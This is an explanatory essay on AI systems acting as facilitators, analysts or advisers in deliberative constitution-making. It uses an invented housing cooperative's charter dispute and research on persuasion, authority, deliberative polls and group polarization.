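# AI as a facilitator of deliberative and participatory constitution-making

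## Constitutions, deliberation and the facilitator's job

A constitution is a text that sets out a group's basic principles, its offices, the limits on their power and the rules for amending the text. Countries have constitutions, and so do clubs, cooperatives and online communities, which may call them charters, statutes or bylaws. Constitution-making is participatory when many ordinary members can contribute to it. It is deliberative when people give reasons, hear other people's reasons and may change their minds before they decide. Either kind of process usually needs a facilitator, who structures the discussion without deciding the outcome. Researchers and civic organisations are now trying out AI systems for parts of that job. It is not yet clear whether such a system can draw out members' views and help them put those views in writing without deciding what the text says.

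### What a constitution does

In *What is a Constitution?*, Bulmer (2017) acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted, but for states he provisionally defines a constitution as a set of fundamental rules that bind everyone, including the legislature. The rules concern institutions, political principles and rights, have wide public legitimacy, and are harder to change than ordinary laws. Bulmer adds that they must meet minimum international standards of democracy and human rights. This last criterion is more a standard for judging constitutions than a description of them, since many authoritarian states have constitutions.

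Bulmer explains the purpose of such rules with an analogy to football. If the team with the ball could rewrite the rules and appoint its own referee, the other side would lose every match or stop playing. A constitution separates the rules from whoever holds office. International IDEA, the intergovernmental organisation that published Bulmer's primer, adds that a constitution may also serve a social function by expressing an identity or values that the community shares.

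Constitutions differ in how much of this social work they do. Bulmer distinguishes procedural constitutions, which mostly set out how people will settle their disagreements, from prescriptive ones, which commit the community to a shared picture of a good society. Canada and the Netherlands come close to the procedural type, South Africa and Ecuador to the prescriptive, and most countries mix the two. The distinction matters early in a facilitator's work because a group that cannot agree on values may still agree on a procedure. A facilitator who assumes that every constitution must open with a list of shared values could push such a group into an unnecessary quarrel.

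The constitutional text is also only part of what governs a group. Groups depend on habits too, and good drafting does not create them. In Canada, for example, a government must keep the support of a majority in the House of Commons. Everyone treats this rule as binding, although the constitutional text does not state it.

### Three settings

People write constitutions, in this broad sense, in three settings. The oldest is the state, where the constitution is the highest law, courts may enforce it, and few citizens can easily leave. The second is associations and local or online communities, whose rules are subject to the law. A member who dislikes the rules can often quit, although quitting a housing cooperative may mean losing a home. In the newest setting, members of the public propose and debate principles for how an AI model such as a chatbot should behave, and the developer may use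 their text to train or instruct it. The people who write these principles do not have to obey them, and a company decides whether to adopt them.

These differences limit how far a result from one setting holds in another. Houlihan and Bisarya (2021) repeatedly note in *Practical Considerations for Public Participation in Constitution-Building* that national constitution-making depends on agreement among parties that already hold power. In Iceland and The Gambia, drafts that came out of broad participation failed once they reached politicians who had never agreed on what to reform. A cooperative whose members all vote on their own charter may need no further approval, so a success there is weak evidence about a country. Likewise, much of the practical guidance is written for states, often ones coming out of a war, and some of it, such as advice on whether to include ex-combatants, is of little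 use to the moderators of a forum.

Evidence on how people talk in small groups probably transfers best to constitution-making, because such groups behave in much the same way whatever they are discussing. Findings about legitimacy and consent transfer less well because they depend on who must live under the text and who has the power to ignore it.

### Taking part and deliberating

A constitution-making process can involve a great many people without any of them discussing anything. In *Consultation, Deliberation and Decision-Making*, Dziedzic (2020) describes consultation as largely one-way communication, in which members of the public supply information and decision-makers must listen but need not act on it. In Nepal's 2008–2012 process, for example, organisers handed people at public meetings a list of 150 questions, and participants often reported that the list was too long and its language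 hard to follow. The process was participatory, but people could answer the questions without hearing from anyone who disagreed with them.

In Mongolia's deliberative poll of 2017, organisers surveyed a random sample of citizens, had them discuss constitutional proposals in depth with experts at hand, and then surveyed them again. Dziedzic reports that support for a two-chamber parliament and for an indirectly elected president fell dramatically between the surveys. The change shows that people reconsidered, but they could have been responding to one another's arguments, the experts' answers or the way the organisers presented the options. The same uncertainty about what changed people's minds applies to any process in which a person or a machine manages the discussion.

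The format alone does not determine whether a process is consultation or deliberation. A town meeting is consultation when residents queue at a microphone, but it may be deliberation when they talk in small groups with time to respond to each other.

### Mini-publics and selection by lot

Deliberation takes time and small groups, so a country's citizens cannot all take part. Open invitations are a poor way to choose participants, because the people who respond tend to have a strong interest in the subject and the means to attend. One answer is a mini-public, a small body, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, that learns about a question and deliberates on it. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are the best-known forms, and Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 such processes worldwide.

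Selection by lot, or sortition, generally has two steps. Organisers send invitations at random, often 10,000 or more for a national assembly, and then hold a second lottery among the people who said yes, with quotas for traits such as sex, age, region and education. If 51 per cent of adults are women and 20 per cent are under thirty, a panel of 100 will have 51 women and 20 people under thirty. The quotas correct only for the traits the organisers chose to measure, so a panel can match the census closely and still consist entirely of people willing to give up several weekends to discuss electoral law.

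Mini-publics usually make recommendations rather than decisions. In British Columbia and Ontario, the assemblies' proposals had to go to a referendum. Houlihan and Bisarya cite research in which people tended to trust proposals from fellow citizens who had studied and discussed a subject more than proposals from politicians, though the research covers a small number of cases, mostly in established democracies. They also warn that a mini-public is no substitute for direct participation by everyone else. A small association may not need a mini-public, since all its members can meet together.

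### The stages, and what a facilitator does at each

Houlihan and Bisarya divide national constitution-making into four phases: initiation, agenda-setting, drafting and approval. They call the model somewhat idealised. The peacebuilding organisation Interpeace (2011) arranges its handbook by task, because constitution-makers do many tasks at once or more than once. A finer division into seven stages is more useful for a facilitator, because the work changes at each stage. Both guides are about national processes run by people, so the facilitator's share of each stage is inferred from the tasks they describe.

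Constitution-making begins with a mandate and rules. Somebody needs the authority to start, and the group has to know who counts as a member, who will write the text, who will vote on it and by what majority. The facilitator puts these questions to the group before anyone argues about content, and records the answers where everyone can see them. Existing law may already settle some of these questions. Ghana's constitution, for example, requires a referendum to have at least 40 per cent turnout and the approval of at least 75 per cent of those voting.

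Then the group settles its agenda, the questions the constitution will answer. In Uganda, about 140 seminars with nearly 100,000 people fed into this stage. A facilitator collects proposals, merges duplicates and asks the group what to take up. Merging can affect how the group later discusses the proposals. If "noise" and "harassment" both end up under "nuisance", the group will tend to treat them as one problem. Dziedzic argues that deliberation is more effective at this stage than later because people can still shape the agenda, whereas consultation on a finished draft risks becoming a formality.

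A facilitator gathering views has to reach people who would not come to a meeting. The facilitator writes questions in plain language, tests them on a few members and offers more than one way to respond. Sometimes the obstacle is practical. Eritrea's constitution-makers gave nomads food and water for several weeks so that they could stay in one place and take part. Once the responses are in, someone has to read them. A national process can bring in tens of thousands of pages, so organisers may well want software for the reading.

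Most people picture a facilitator leading a discussion. The facilitator keeps time, invites quiet members to speak, asks for the reasons behind claims, passes questions to experts and checks that both sides recognise their views in a summary. The role does not include advising the group on which option is better.

During drafting, somebody turns the group's decisions into sentences. The facilitator tracks which decision each clause comes from, brings the draft back to the members, and marks where they still disagree so that vague wording does not hide it. A text with many contributors can be incoherent. Houlihan and Bisarya cite Brazil's 1988 constitution, which mixes often conflicting ideological positions because the process that produced it was highly participatory but had little coordination.

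In ratification, the people who will live under a constitution accept or reject it. The facilitator's task is to see that voters have the final text, know what has changed since the last draft and can hear the arguments for and against it. A yes vote is limited evidence of agreement. New constitutions almost always pass at a referendum, while amendments pass only about 60 per cent of the time, and authoritarian governments have used referendums to give the appearance of consent.

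Amendment comes last, but a facilitator can help with it most years earlier, by recording why the group chose each clause. Without that record, later members have to guess what a clause was for. Some constitutions require people to consider amendment at set intervals. In Micronesia, for example, the congress must ask voters every ten years whether to call a constitutional convention.

### Language models and the roles they can fill

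Most of the AI systems people now propose for this work are large language models, which are programs trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. A model produces whole passages by repeating this prediction, and developers train it further to follow instructions. Users give the model a text prompt, typically an instruction plus material such as a meeting transcript. The output can be fluent but false, and it can lean towards views common in the training text.

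The same model can fill different roles depending on its prompt. An AI facilitator intervenes during a conversation, for instance by inviting someone to speak or asking the reason for an objection. An AI analyst works on what people have already said and might sort several thousand comments into themes. An AI drafter writes text for the group to consider. An AI delegate takes a person's place and argues with other delegates. Organisers build it from that person's stated preferences, or only from demographic data. In practice these roles overlap. A facilitator that summarises the last half hour is also doing some analysis and drafting, and members may not notice that its role has changed.

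Chwalisz and colleagues, most of whom work with the research institute DemocracyNext, place such uses on a spectrum from strengthening people's own ability to deliberate to substituting for it. A private hint to a novice human facilitator is near the strengthening end. An automatic moderator that enforces fixed speaking times, whatever the emotion or context, is near the substituting end. So is a machine summary that organisers hand back to a group as "what you said", which practitioners describe as a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own words. Chwalisz and colleagues argue their case without testing the tools against each other, and they describe as a hypothesis the idea that decisions are more legitimate when a process exercises people's capacities.

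Delegates are the hardest of the four to reconcile with deliberation. If two delegates reach an agreement, no member has heard a reason or had the chance to change their mind, even if each delegate reproduced its owner's opinions accurately.

### An invented cooperative

The steps are easier to follow through a single case. The case used here is invented, so it can illustrate the method but isn't evidence that the method works.

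A housing cooperative with 60 members is writing its first charter. The members share a group chat, a mailing list and a noticeboard. In an early questionnaire, large majorities supported the principles that members may speak freely in these channels and that the cooperative protects its members from harassment. Hardly anyone saw a difficulty with adopting both.

Then the roof repair went over budget. For several weeks one member posted about how the treasurer had handled it, naming the treasurer and sometimes posting three times a day. The treasurer called this harassment and asked for it to stop. Other members replied that without the posts nobody would have heard about the overspend. Each side appealed to a principle that nearly everyone had endorsed. This is a value tension, a case in which two principles that a group accepts require incompatible things.

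Five members sit on the charter committee, and the charter needs a two-thirds majority of all members, or 40 votes. The committee is considering using an AI system to help run the discussion. A few members want a moderator who can delete posts, a few want no rules on speech, and the rest have not said what they think.

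## How facilitation differs from authoritative advice

The charter committee could describe the quarrel over the treasurer to a language model and ask which rule on speech the cooperative should adopt. The model would answer within seconds, and the answer might be sensible. Whether the members were still writing their own charter would depend on how they used the answer and what else they had given the model to do.

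### Three roles

A facilitator helps members act on their own reasons. If two members are talking past each other about harassment, the facilitator might ask each what they fear would happen under the other's rule, then leave the group to judge which fear is better founded. An adviser offers reasons for the members to weigh. It might suggest a limit of one post a day on any one subject, because this would stop the flood of messages without silencing the criticism. An authority expects members to accept its view instead of weighing the reasons themselves. A committee that closes the question because "the AI has looked at it" has used the system as an authority, even if nobody gave an order and the answer came with many reasons and qualifications.

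This idea of authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz discusses two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide on the reasons that already apply to the two of them, such as what each promised the other. They should then act on the decision instead of those reasons, since otherwise going to arbitration would be pointless. Raz calls such a decision pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces the other reasons, and he thinks accepting one can be rational. On his account, an authority is normally legitimate if people follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by working things out for themselves. Raz later added that the question must be one on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, a condition that matters a good deal for constitutions.

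A similar argument applies to belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes this as the track-record argument and credits it to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if a source is reliably right more often than a person is, that person should adopt its verdicts outright, because mixing in other evidence risks lowering accuracy.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that a chatbot could hold this kind of authority. Mizrahi (2025) recounts the argument in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. An authority must know or understand more than a novice, but language models seem to have no beliefs and so no knowledge. Hauswald therefore changes the definition, so that deferring to a model means treating its output as a strong enough sign of truth to base a belief on, provided that its outputs reliably correlate with the truth.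 People already treat thermometers in much this way. Mizrahi objects that a model may produce text without regard to truth and that it cannot take responsibility for that text. *Experts or Authorities?*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, takes a middle position. According to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, the paper argues that AI cannot be an expert and holds at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

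For the committee, the important part of Hauswald's definition is the proviso about reliability. An output can be a reliable sign only where a correct answer exists. There is a correct answer to whether the law lets a cooperative suspend a member, but not to whether free criticism should come before the treasurer's peace of mind, or at least not one that anyone can check. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes the general point that questions on which legitimate perspectives diverge have no verifiable answer, and that a model's scores in mathematics or coding do not establish that it reasons well about them. So even if Hauswald is right about medicine or tax law, his argument doesn't apply to the most contested parts of a charter.

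Lange argues that AI output should not replace a person's own reasons, even on questions that have right answers. He worries that model output lacks the signs of hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user of a mistake, and that models' success elsewhere makes them look infallible. He wants users to add the output to their own reasons, and to avoid deferring to it when the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The first and last of these conditions would hold at almost any charter meeting, because nobody has validated a chatbot on the government of that particular building and the members know things about one another that no prompt contains.

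### Why the line matters

Experiments on persuasion suggest that remembering that advice is only advice does little to protect members from being swayed by it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Some talked to a person and others to an AI system instructed to persuade them by supplying information. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

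The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A group should therefore probably limit how much its facilitator writes. But the limited AI still moved opinions about as far as a coached elite debater could, and few cooperatives would ask such a debater to both chair the charter meeting and argue for one of the drafts.

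Each of these systems was told to persuade one person of a given position, not to facilitate a group discussion, so the figures don't measure how far an AI facilitator shifts a group. Other experiments have measured that directly. There is still reason for care, because people probably changed their minds in response to a quick supply of relevant facts, and a chatbot also provides this when somebody in a meeting asks it a question. Many members will be used to asking chatbots for advice. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, observe that people already get both personal and highly specialised advice from language models.

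### Process and content

Facilitators distinguish between process and content interventions, which is supposed to keep them out of the argument. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) defines process interventions as those that give a discussion structure, by setting an agenda, keeping time, managing who takes part or helping the group pull together what it has said. In a content intervention, the facilitator contributes a judgment, an interpretation, a recommendation or new information.

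Their own experiment shows how quickly facilitation can turn into advice. Groups of five had to choose a city for a sporting event, some with a human facilitator and some with a language model. Both kinds of facilitator were told to make sure that everyone spoke and shared what they knew, and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons. Neither had any information about the cities. The scoreboard was harmless there because the researchers had checked beforehand that people agreed on whether each fact was good, bad or neutral. In the cooperative, some members see "anyone can post about the treasurer" as an advantage and others see it as a drawback, so a system that lists it as either one takes a side.

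Human facilitators face the same difficulty. Hardy, Fisher and Hartz-Karp (2013), in *The unsung heroes of a deliberative process*, write that a facilitator should stay independent while balancing the group's process, its task and the individuals in it, which is often as much an art as a craft. Theory has been of limited help. Moore, in *Following From the Front*, calls facilitation a black box, indispensable in practice but largely absent from theories of deliberation. These theories value what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the "unforced force" of the better argument, but a facilitator who starts, guides and cuts short a discussion is applying some force. In *Opening the black box*, an interview with the researcher Oliver Escobar, the interviewer notes that Claudia Landwehr blames the neglect on deliberative democrats' lack of interest in leadership. Escobar finds some of these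 explanations plausible and adds that theorists who work very abstractly tend not to look at front-line practice.

Landwehr's explanation is perhaps the more useful one for a committee considering software. A group that sees its facilitator as a kind of leader will ask who appointed it and how to remove it, but is unlikely to ask either question if it sees the facilitator as a neutral utility. The temptation to treat it as a utility is partly financial, since Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

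### Four hard cases

Suppose a member asks what rules other housing charters have on harassment in shared channels. Any useful answer adds information, so it is a content intervention, but refusing to answer would leave the group less informed just to keep the system within the definition of a facilitator. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert, who has advised other countries on their constitutions, recommends something like this service in Retro Report's *An Enlightened Idea*: AI can read all the world's constitutions, in any language, and report back. The system influences the group through the charters it selects. If it finds five that let a moderator delete posts, deletion will look normal, and nobody will know about thirty others that do without it. The system can reasonably answer as an adviser if it labels the answer as advice, quotes each clause with its source and includes charters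 that treat the matter in opposite ways. Members from both camps should choose the search terms, and somebody should open the sources, because models sometimes invent them.

A draft clause would bar members more than two months behind on their monthly charges from voting on the charter or its amendments. Eight members are behind, and most of the other 52 like the clause. A facilitator that only kept time and tidied sentences would help them pass it, while one that called the clause unjust would be taking part in the debate. It could instead ask who would lose something under the clause and whether those people have spoken. This is fair only if it asks the same question about every clause, because asking it about this one alone would tell the members what to think.

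Several members also believe that the treasurer overspent on the roof without approval, but the minutes show that the management board approved the extra cost in advance. The facilitator will affect the argument either way, since correcting the claim helps the treasurer's side and staying silent helps the critics. It can post the passage from the minutes and ask the group whether it bears on the claim. This still intervenes in the content of the discussion, but any member can check it in a minute. If a correction rests only on what a model absorbed in training, the group cannot check it in the same way, and a person with relevant knowledge should take the question. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues along these lines against treating AI as a superior carrier of information, and prefers a system in which human intermediaries contest one another's claims. Relying on people is slower, and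 in a cooperative with no lawyer among its members, a false belief about the law might well survive until the vote.

In all three cases the system could stay silent, but it can't once the group asks for a summary. After an evening of 90 messages, the members want half a page. Most of the messages repeat that the posts about the treasurer were useful, or that they were cruel. One member mentioned once that she has posted nothing since the quarrel began because she does not want to be next. If the system keeps only the most frequent points, it will leave hers out, although it may be the best evidence anyone has offered about how free the channel is. If it gives her a third of the page, it will overstate how many people share her worry. The members can reduce the system's discretion by agreeing on a rule before they start. For instance, the summary might list each distinct reason once, with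 the number of people who gave it, though somebody would still have to decide when two reasons are distinct. The rule might also let anyone add a missing point before the summary goes out.

### Tests a group can apply

Three questions about the particular contribution help more in cases like these, which the labels "process" and "content" do not settle. The first is who chose the question that the contribution addresses. When a member asks about other charters, the answer serves an inquiry the group has already begun. If the system tells members, unprompted, that most cooperatives appoint a moderator, it has put moderators on the agenda. The standing question about who loses under a clause passes this test if the members adopted it as a rule, but fails if the developer built it in without telling them.

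A group should also ask whether members can easily reject the AI's contribution. A formal right to object is not enough, because a draft clause tends to stay once it is in the shared document. A member who wants it removed has to say so in front of neighbours, perhaps late in the evening when everyone wants to go home. The committee can make rejection easier by asking for at least two versions of each clause, letting members object privately, and leaving a clause out unless people choose to include it.

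The third question is whether the system would act the same if the sides were swapped. To test this, the committee can copy the transcript and exchange the positions, so that the treasurer now posts three times a day and the critic asks for protection, and run the system on both versions. It can then compare how often the system invites each side to speak, how it words each side's claims and what it cuts. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the committee would need to run each version several times.

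The swap would not catch a system that treated the two camps identically but dropped a third idea, such as a separate channel for complaints, from every summary. Equal treatment is also the wrong standard when one side's claim is false, as with the minutes. *DeliberationBench* (2026) instead compares a model's influence on users' views with the changes of opinion in deliberative polls, before-and-after surveys of the kind Mongolia held. It acknowledges as a limitation that a model might sometimes influence people for the better while moving them the opposite way from a poll, and that penalising the model would then be a mistake.

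### The argument for keeping AI to facilitation

The case against letting the facilitator recommend anything runs as follows:

1. A charter has a claim on its members because they adopted it for reasons of their own.
2. Members who adopt a rule because of who recommended it have not adopted it for reasons of their own.
3. Members are likely to give an AI system's recommendation more weight than its reasons deserve, especially when the same system runs their discussion.
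4. An AI system that runs the discussion should therefore make no recommendations.

The claim about where a charter gets its force cannot be complete, since most people live under constitutions they had no part in writing. It is more plausible for 60 people voting on their first charter. Raz's later condition also supports it, because deciding the basic rules of a shared home for oneself seems valuable in itself.

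The claim about borrowed reasons is too strong. Members may have good reasons to let a lawyer settle the wording on liability, and deferring is then their own choice. The claim is more plausible for conflicts of values, where no adviser has a track record that would justify deference.

The evidence that members would overrate an AI system's recommendations is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion of one person at a time, and Lange's points about opacity and apparent infallibility are philosophical. Flechtner adds a reason to distrust fluent output. Across 1,980 runs in which five AI agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies, the discussions matched human ones in respectfulness and justification, but the agents began with about a third of the diversity of perspectives. A group that judged such a system by the way it discussed a topic would probably overestimate how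 many points of view its recommendation reflected. Having one system both facilitate and advise is a further worry, and common sense may be enough to justify it. A facilitator that also writes the summary can make its own recommendation look like the direction the group was already taking.

If these repairs hold, the argument supports keeping facilitation separate from advice. It would still allow a group to take advice from an AI system, as long as that system is not also the facilitator.

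### If neutrality is impossible

Critics reply that a facilitator who avoids recommendations steers the group anyway, so separating facilitation from advice protects nobody. Some evidence supports the first claim. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* compares groups that used a method called Dynamic Facilitation, groups that used a mixture of methods and groups that organised themselves. Members of the Dynamic Facilitation group reported a much wider range of views among themselves than the others did, possibly because they had listened to one another without interrupting. A group that believes it is deeply divided may settle for a charter of procedures, while one that believes it agrees may open with shared values. Human moderators also have biases, so replacing the AI with a person would not remove the problem.

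The objection is only partly right, because influence comes in degrees. The order of speakers may affect a decision a little, and a recommendation from the chair will usually affect it more. Members can also see the order of speakers and change it. The objection does rule out advertising any facilitator as neutral, which may matter more for software than for people. Coan and Surden (2025) compare the seeming objectivity of legal analysis by language models to an old hope among legal formalists that clearer law could remove human subjectivity from judging. Members who share that hope will see no need to run a swap test. The committee would do better to publish the system's instructions and tell members what it has and has not checked.

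### If silence permits injustice

The other objection is that a facilitator who never judges will sometimes help a majority do wrong. Suppose the group has followed every procedure and everyone has heard the eight members in arrears, but 45 people still intend to take away their vote. The facilitator then helps them write that decision clearly. Outside law might protect the eight, or other members might speak up for them, but a small and unpopular minority can hardly count on either.

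A better reply is for the group to announce a set of minimum rights before anyone knows which clauses might violate them. These might provide that no clause may remove a member's vote, and that no one may be penalized for what they said during the drafting. The system flags any clause that seems to violate a rule and quotes the rule. Applying a published standard is a much smaller intervention than giving its own view of justice. In a similar arrangement, South Africa's negotiators agreed in 1993 on 34 principles that bound the assembly writing the final constitution, and in 1996 the Constitutional Court sent the first text back because parts of it did not comply.

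In South Africa, judges applied the floor, and a cooperative also needs people to settle disputes about what its floor means. Members could disagree, for instance, about whether a suspension that ends when the debt is paid "removes" a vote. It is also hard to say who should write the floor. If a simple majority writes it, it may not protect the eight. If the developer or an outside body writes it, the members are still under an authority in Raz's sense, though a narrow and visible one. The best compromise is probably a short floor drawn from rights that the law or widely accepted standards already protect, which members can read before they agree to use the system.

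### Advice from outside the discussion

Constitution-makers had to manage outside advice long before AI. Retro Report describes James Madison preparing for the American convention of 1787 by asking people how their state governments were working, so that the framers could adapt what they learned and not just copy it. Albert's own work abroad began, by his account, with requests from the countries concerned. At the other extreme, American occupation officials in Japan in 1946 rejected the Japanese government's draft constitution and wrote their own in about a week. The Japanese parliament debated the resulting bill and passed it with amendments. It could formally have refused, but the country was under military occupation. A few cases cannot show how often foreign advice has turned into foreign authorship, but they suggest asking who requested the adviser and what would have happened if the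 advice had been refused. Those are also two of the questions to ask about an AI system's contributions.

The cooperative could get its advice in writing, outside the meeting. The committee writes the question, and a lawyer, or a second AI system that has no part in the discussion, prepares a short note of options. For each option, the note gives an example of a charter that uses it and the problems other groups have had with it, with a source for both. The note does not rank the options, and members can add their own. If a machine prepares the note, a named person should check it and answer for it. Sparrow et al. (2025) give a philosophical reason for this in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that making an assertion is an action, so if nobody can hold machines responsible for their actions, nobody can hold them accountable for the worth of what they assert. A list of options can still steer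 members by what it omits, though they have more time to notice an omission on paper than during a meeting.

How much of the work a group can hand over to AI may also depend on the stage. In the abstract of *Should AI Write Your Constitution?*, published in The Living Library, Albert and the AI law scholar Kevin Frazier argue that the steps of constitution-making require different degrees of popular participation. In some steps, they say, people could prudently collaborate with AI or let it work autonomously. They expect most people to answer the title's question with an emphatic no, which they find understandable. They draw on their experience as advisers and, according to Acast's description of *Richard Albert & Kevin Frazier on Using AI to Draft Constitutions*, on a survey of constitution writers from around the world.

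In the cooperative, the principle would let a system collect other charters or check a draft for inconsistent terms mostly on its own, with a person reviewing the result. The system and the members would work together to turn a decision into a clause. The members alone would choose between free criticism and protection from harassment, and cast the final vote. But the name of a step does not always show how much participation it needs. A seemingly clerical step such as merging duplicate proposals can settle a question that belonged to the members, for example by combining noise and harassment into "nuisance".

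## What deliberation research says about good discussion

The charter committee can't judge a facilitator without some idea of what a good discussion is. Political theorists have proposed standards, and since the 1990s researchers have observed real groups trying to meet them, though few of those groups were writing a constitution.

### Four norms and a revision

Most deliberative theories hold that people should give reasons, stay open to changing their minds, take part as equals, and not coerce each other. In Habermas's version, anyone able to speak may join in, make or question any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. A rule is justified only if everyone it affects could agree to it in such a discussion. No real meeting comes close to this standard, but it still helps in comparing them. For example, if members of a housing cooperative keep quiet because a neighbour on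 the board decides who gets the larger flats, their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), expect people to go on disagreeing about morality and ask how they should treat one another while they do. They think citizens owe each other reasons that anyone else looking for fair terms could accept. For example, a treasurer who wants members to stop posting attacks on officers needs a reason beyond his own position and wishes, such as that nobody will volunteer for office if members can attack officers every day. Gutmann and Thompson also want each side to reject as little as possible of what the other believes. They treat decisions as binding for now but open to challenge, roughly as an amendment clause does.

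Critics replied that these standards suit people who are used to arguing calmly in general terms. In 1997 Lynn Sanders argued for giving a larger place to testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own way. In 2010 Jane Mansbridge and colleagues accepted that people may also bring their self-interest into deliberation, provided that fairness limits what they ask for. Mansbridge and others later replaced "reasons" with the broader "relevant considerations", which can include emotions and personal stories. Under the revised theory, the treasurer may begin by describing what it is like to open the group chat each morning. The member who stopped posting because she did not want to be next has contributed too, although she made no argument. If the committee tells an AI system to extract arguments from the transcript, the system may well drop both contributions.

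### Fishkin's three-way conflict

The political scientist James Fishkin holds that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes them as political equality (each voice or vote counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people consider the issue thoughtfully). A mass vote achieves equality and inclusion but little deliberation. An online forum may achieve inclusion and some deliberation, but organised groups and people with better access can dominate it. Small structured meetings can achieve equality and deliberation but are hard to scale up.

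Time is part of the problem. If each of the cooperative's 60 members speaks for five minutes, five hours pass before anyone can reply. Motivation is another part. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, point out that one opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything, so people have little incentive to study an issue or weigh the arguments. In a group of a dozen, each person's view clearly matters. The conflict is therefore milder in the cooperative than in a country, because all the members can take part if they split into small groups.

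Fishkin's answer for larger populations is the deliberative poll, which he first ran in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). A random sample discusses the question on behalf of everyone else, which sacrifices mass participation to keep the other two goals. Mongolia's poll on its constitution used the same method.

### A deliberative poll, step by step

Fishkin and his colleagues ran one such poll, America in One Room, in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. The research organisation NORC recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from around the country and surveyed them before they saw any material. A comparison group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions before and after, but did not receive a briefing or take part in discussions.

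The briefing set out the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked it. Participants then discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators were trained to cover both sides and give no hint of their own views. Each group agreed on questions to ask panels of experts who disagreed with one another. At the end, participants filled in the survey again in confidence. They never took a vote or a show of hands, and no group had to reach agreement.

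On 26 of the 47 proposals, the two parties were sharply opposed at the start. Fishkin and colleagues report average support on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Five of the 26 show how varied the movements were:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
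| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The change was statistically significant relative to the comparison group on 20 of them, including the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring. On the Green New Deal, the parties moved slightly further apart. Warmth towards the other party rose by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans on a 100-point scale, but both had started at about 20 and remained well below the midpoint. The comparison group hardly changed.

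Among people who started at 0 or 10, the two camps converged on all 26 proposals. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* presents this as the overall result and reports that later polls on climate and democratic reform repeated the pattern. Some convergence was to be expected, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the participants converged more than the comparison group, which faced the same limit.

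Some of the effects faded, but when Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed up about a year later, they still found significant differences in voting intention between the participants and the comparison group (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

The comparison group makes us fairly confident that the weekend changed people's opinions, but as in Mongolia, it is harder to say which part of the process did so. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only the information changed little, which suggests that discussion matters. But a change of opinion does not prove that anyone weighed the arguments. *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology* notes that researchers often infer deliberation by ruling out other influences. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers more direct evidence, linking changes of opinion to people's selective uptake of well-reasoned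 arguments.

Fishkin's method protects people from pressure partly by never asking the group to decide anything. A cooperative writing a charter has to agree on its wording and then vote on it, so much of that pressure returns. The cooperative can copy the briefing, the mixed groups and the secret ballot, but it cannot learn from the Dallas results what happens when a group of 13 must also write a clause.

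### Groups that become more extreme

In many other settings, discussion has polarized people. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes how members of a group regularly move towards a more extreme version of whatever they already leaned towards. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of people estimating, on a scale from 0 to 8, how likely a product is to reach a sales target. If their median answer before talking is 6, the group's judgment will usually be 7, and if it is 3, the group's judgment will usually be 2.

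Sunstein gives two causes. One is a limited pool of arguments. In a group where most people favour strict moderation, most of the arguments will favour it too, and each member learns a few new ones. The other is social influence, since people take cues from others about what is true and care what others think of them. He illustrates the strength of this influence with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people matched the length of a line to one of three others. They almost never made a mistake in ordinary circumstances, but they erred 36.8 per cent of the time when the rest of the group, secretly working with Asch, gave a wrong answer.

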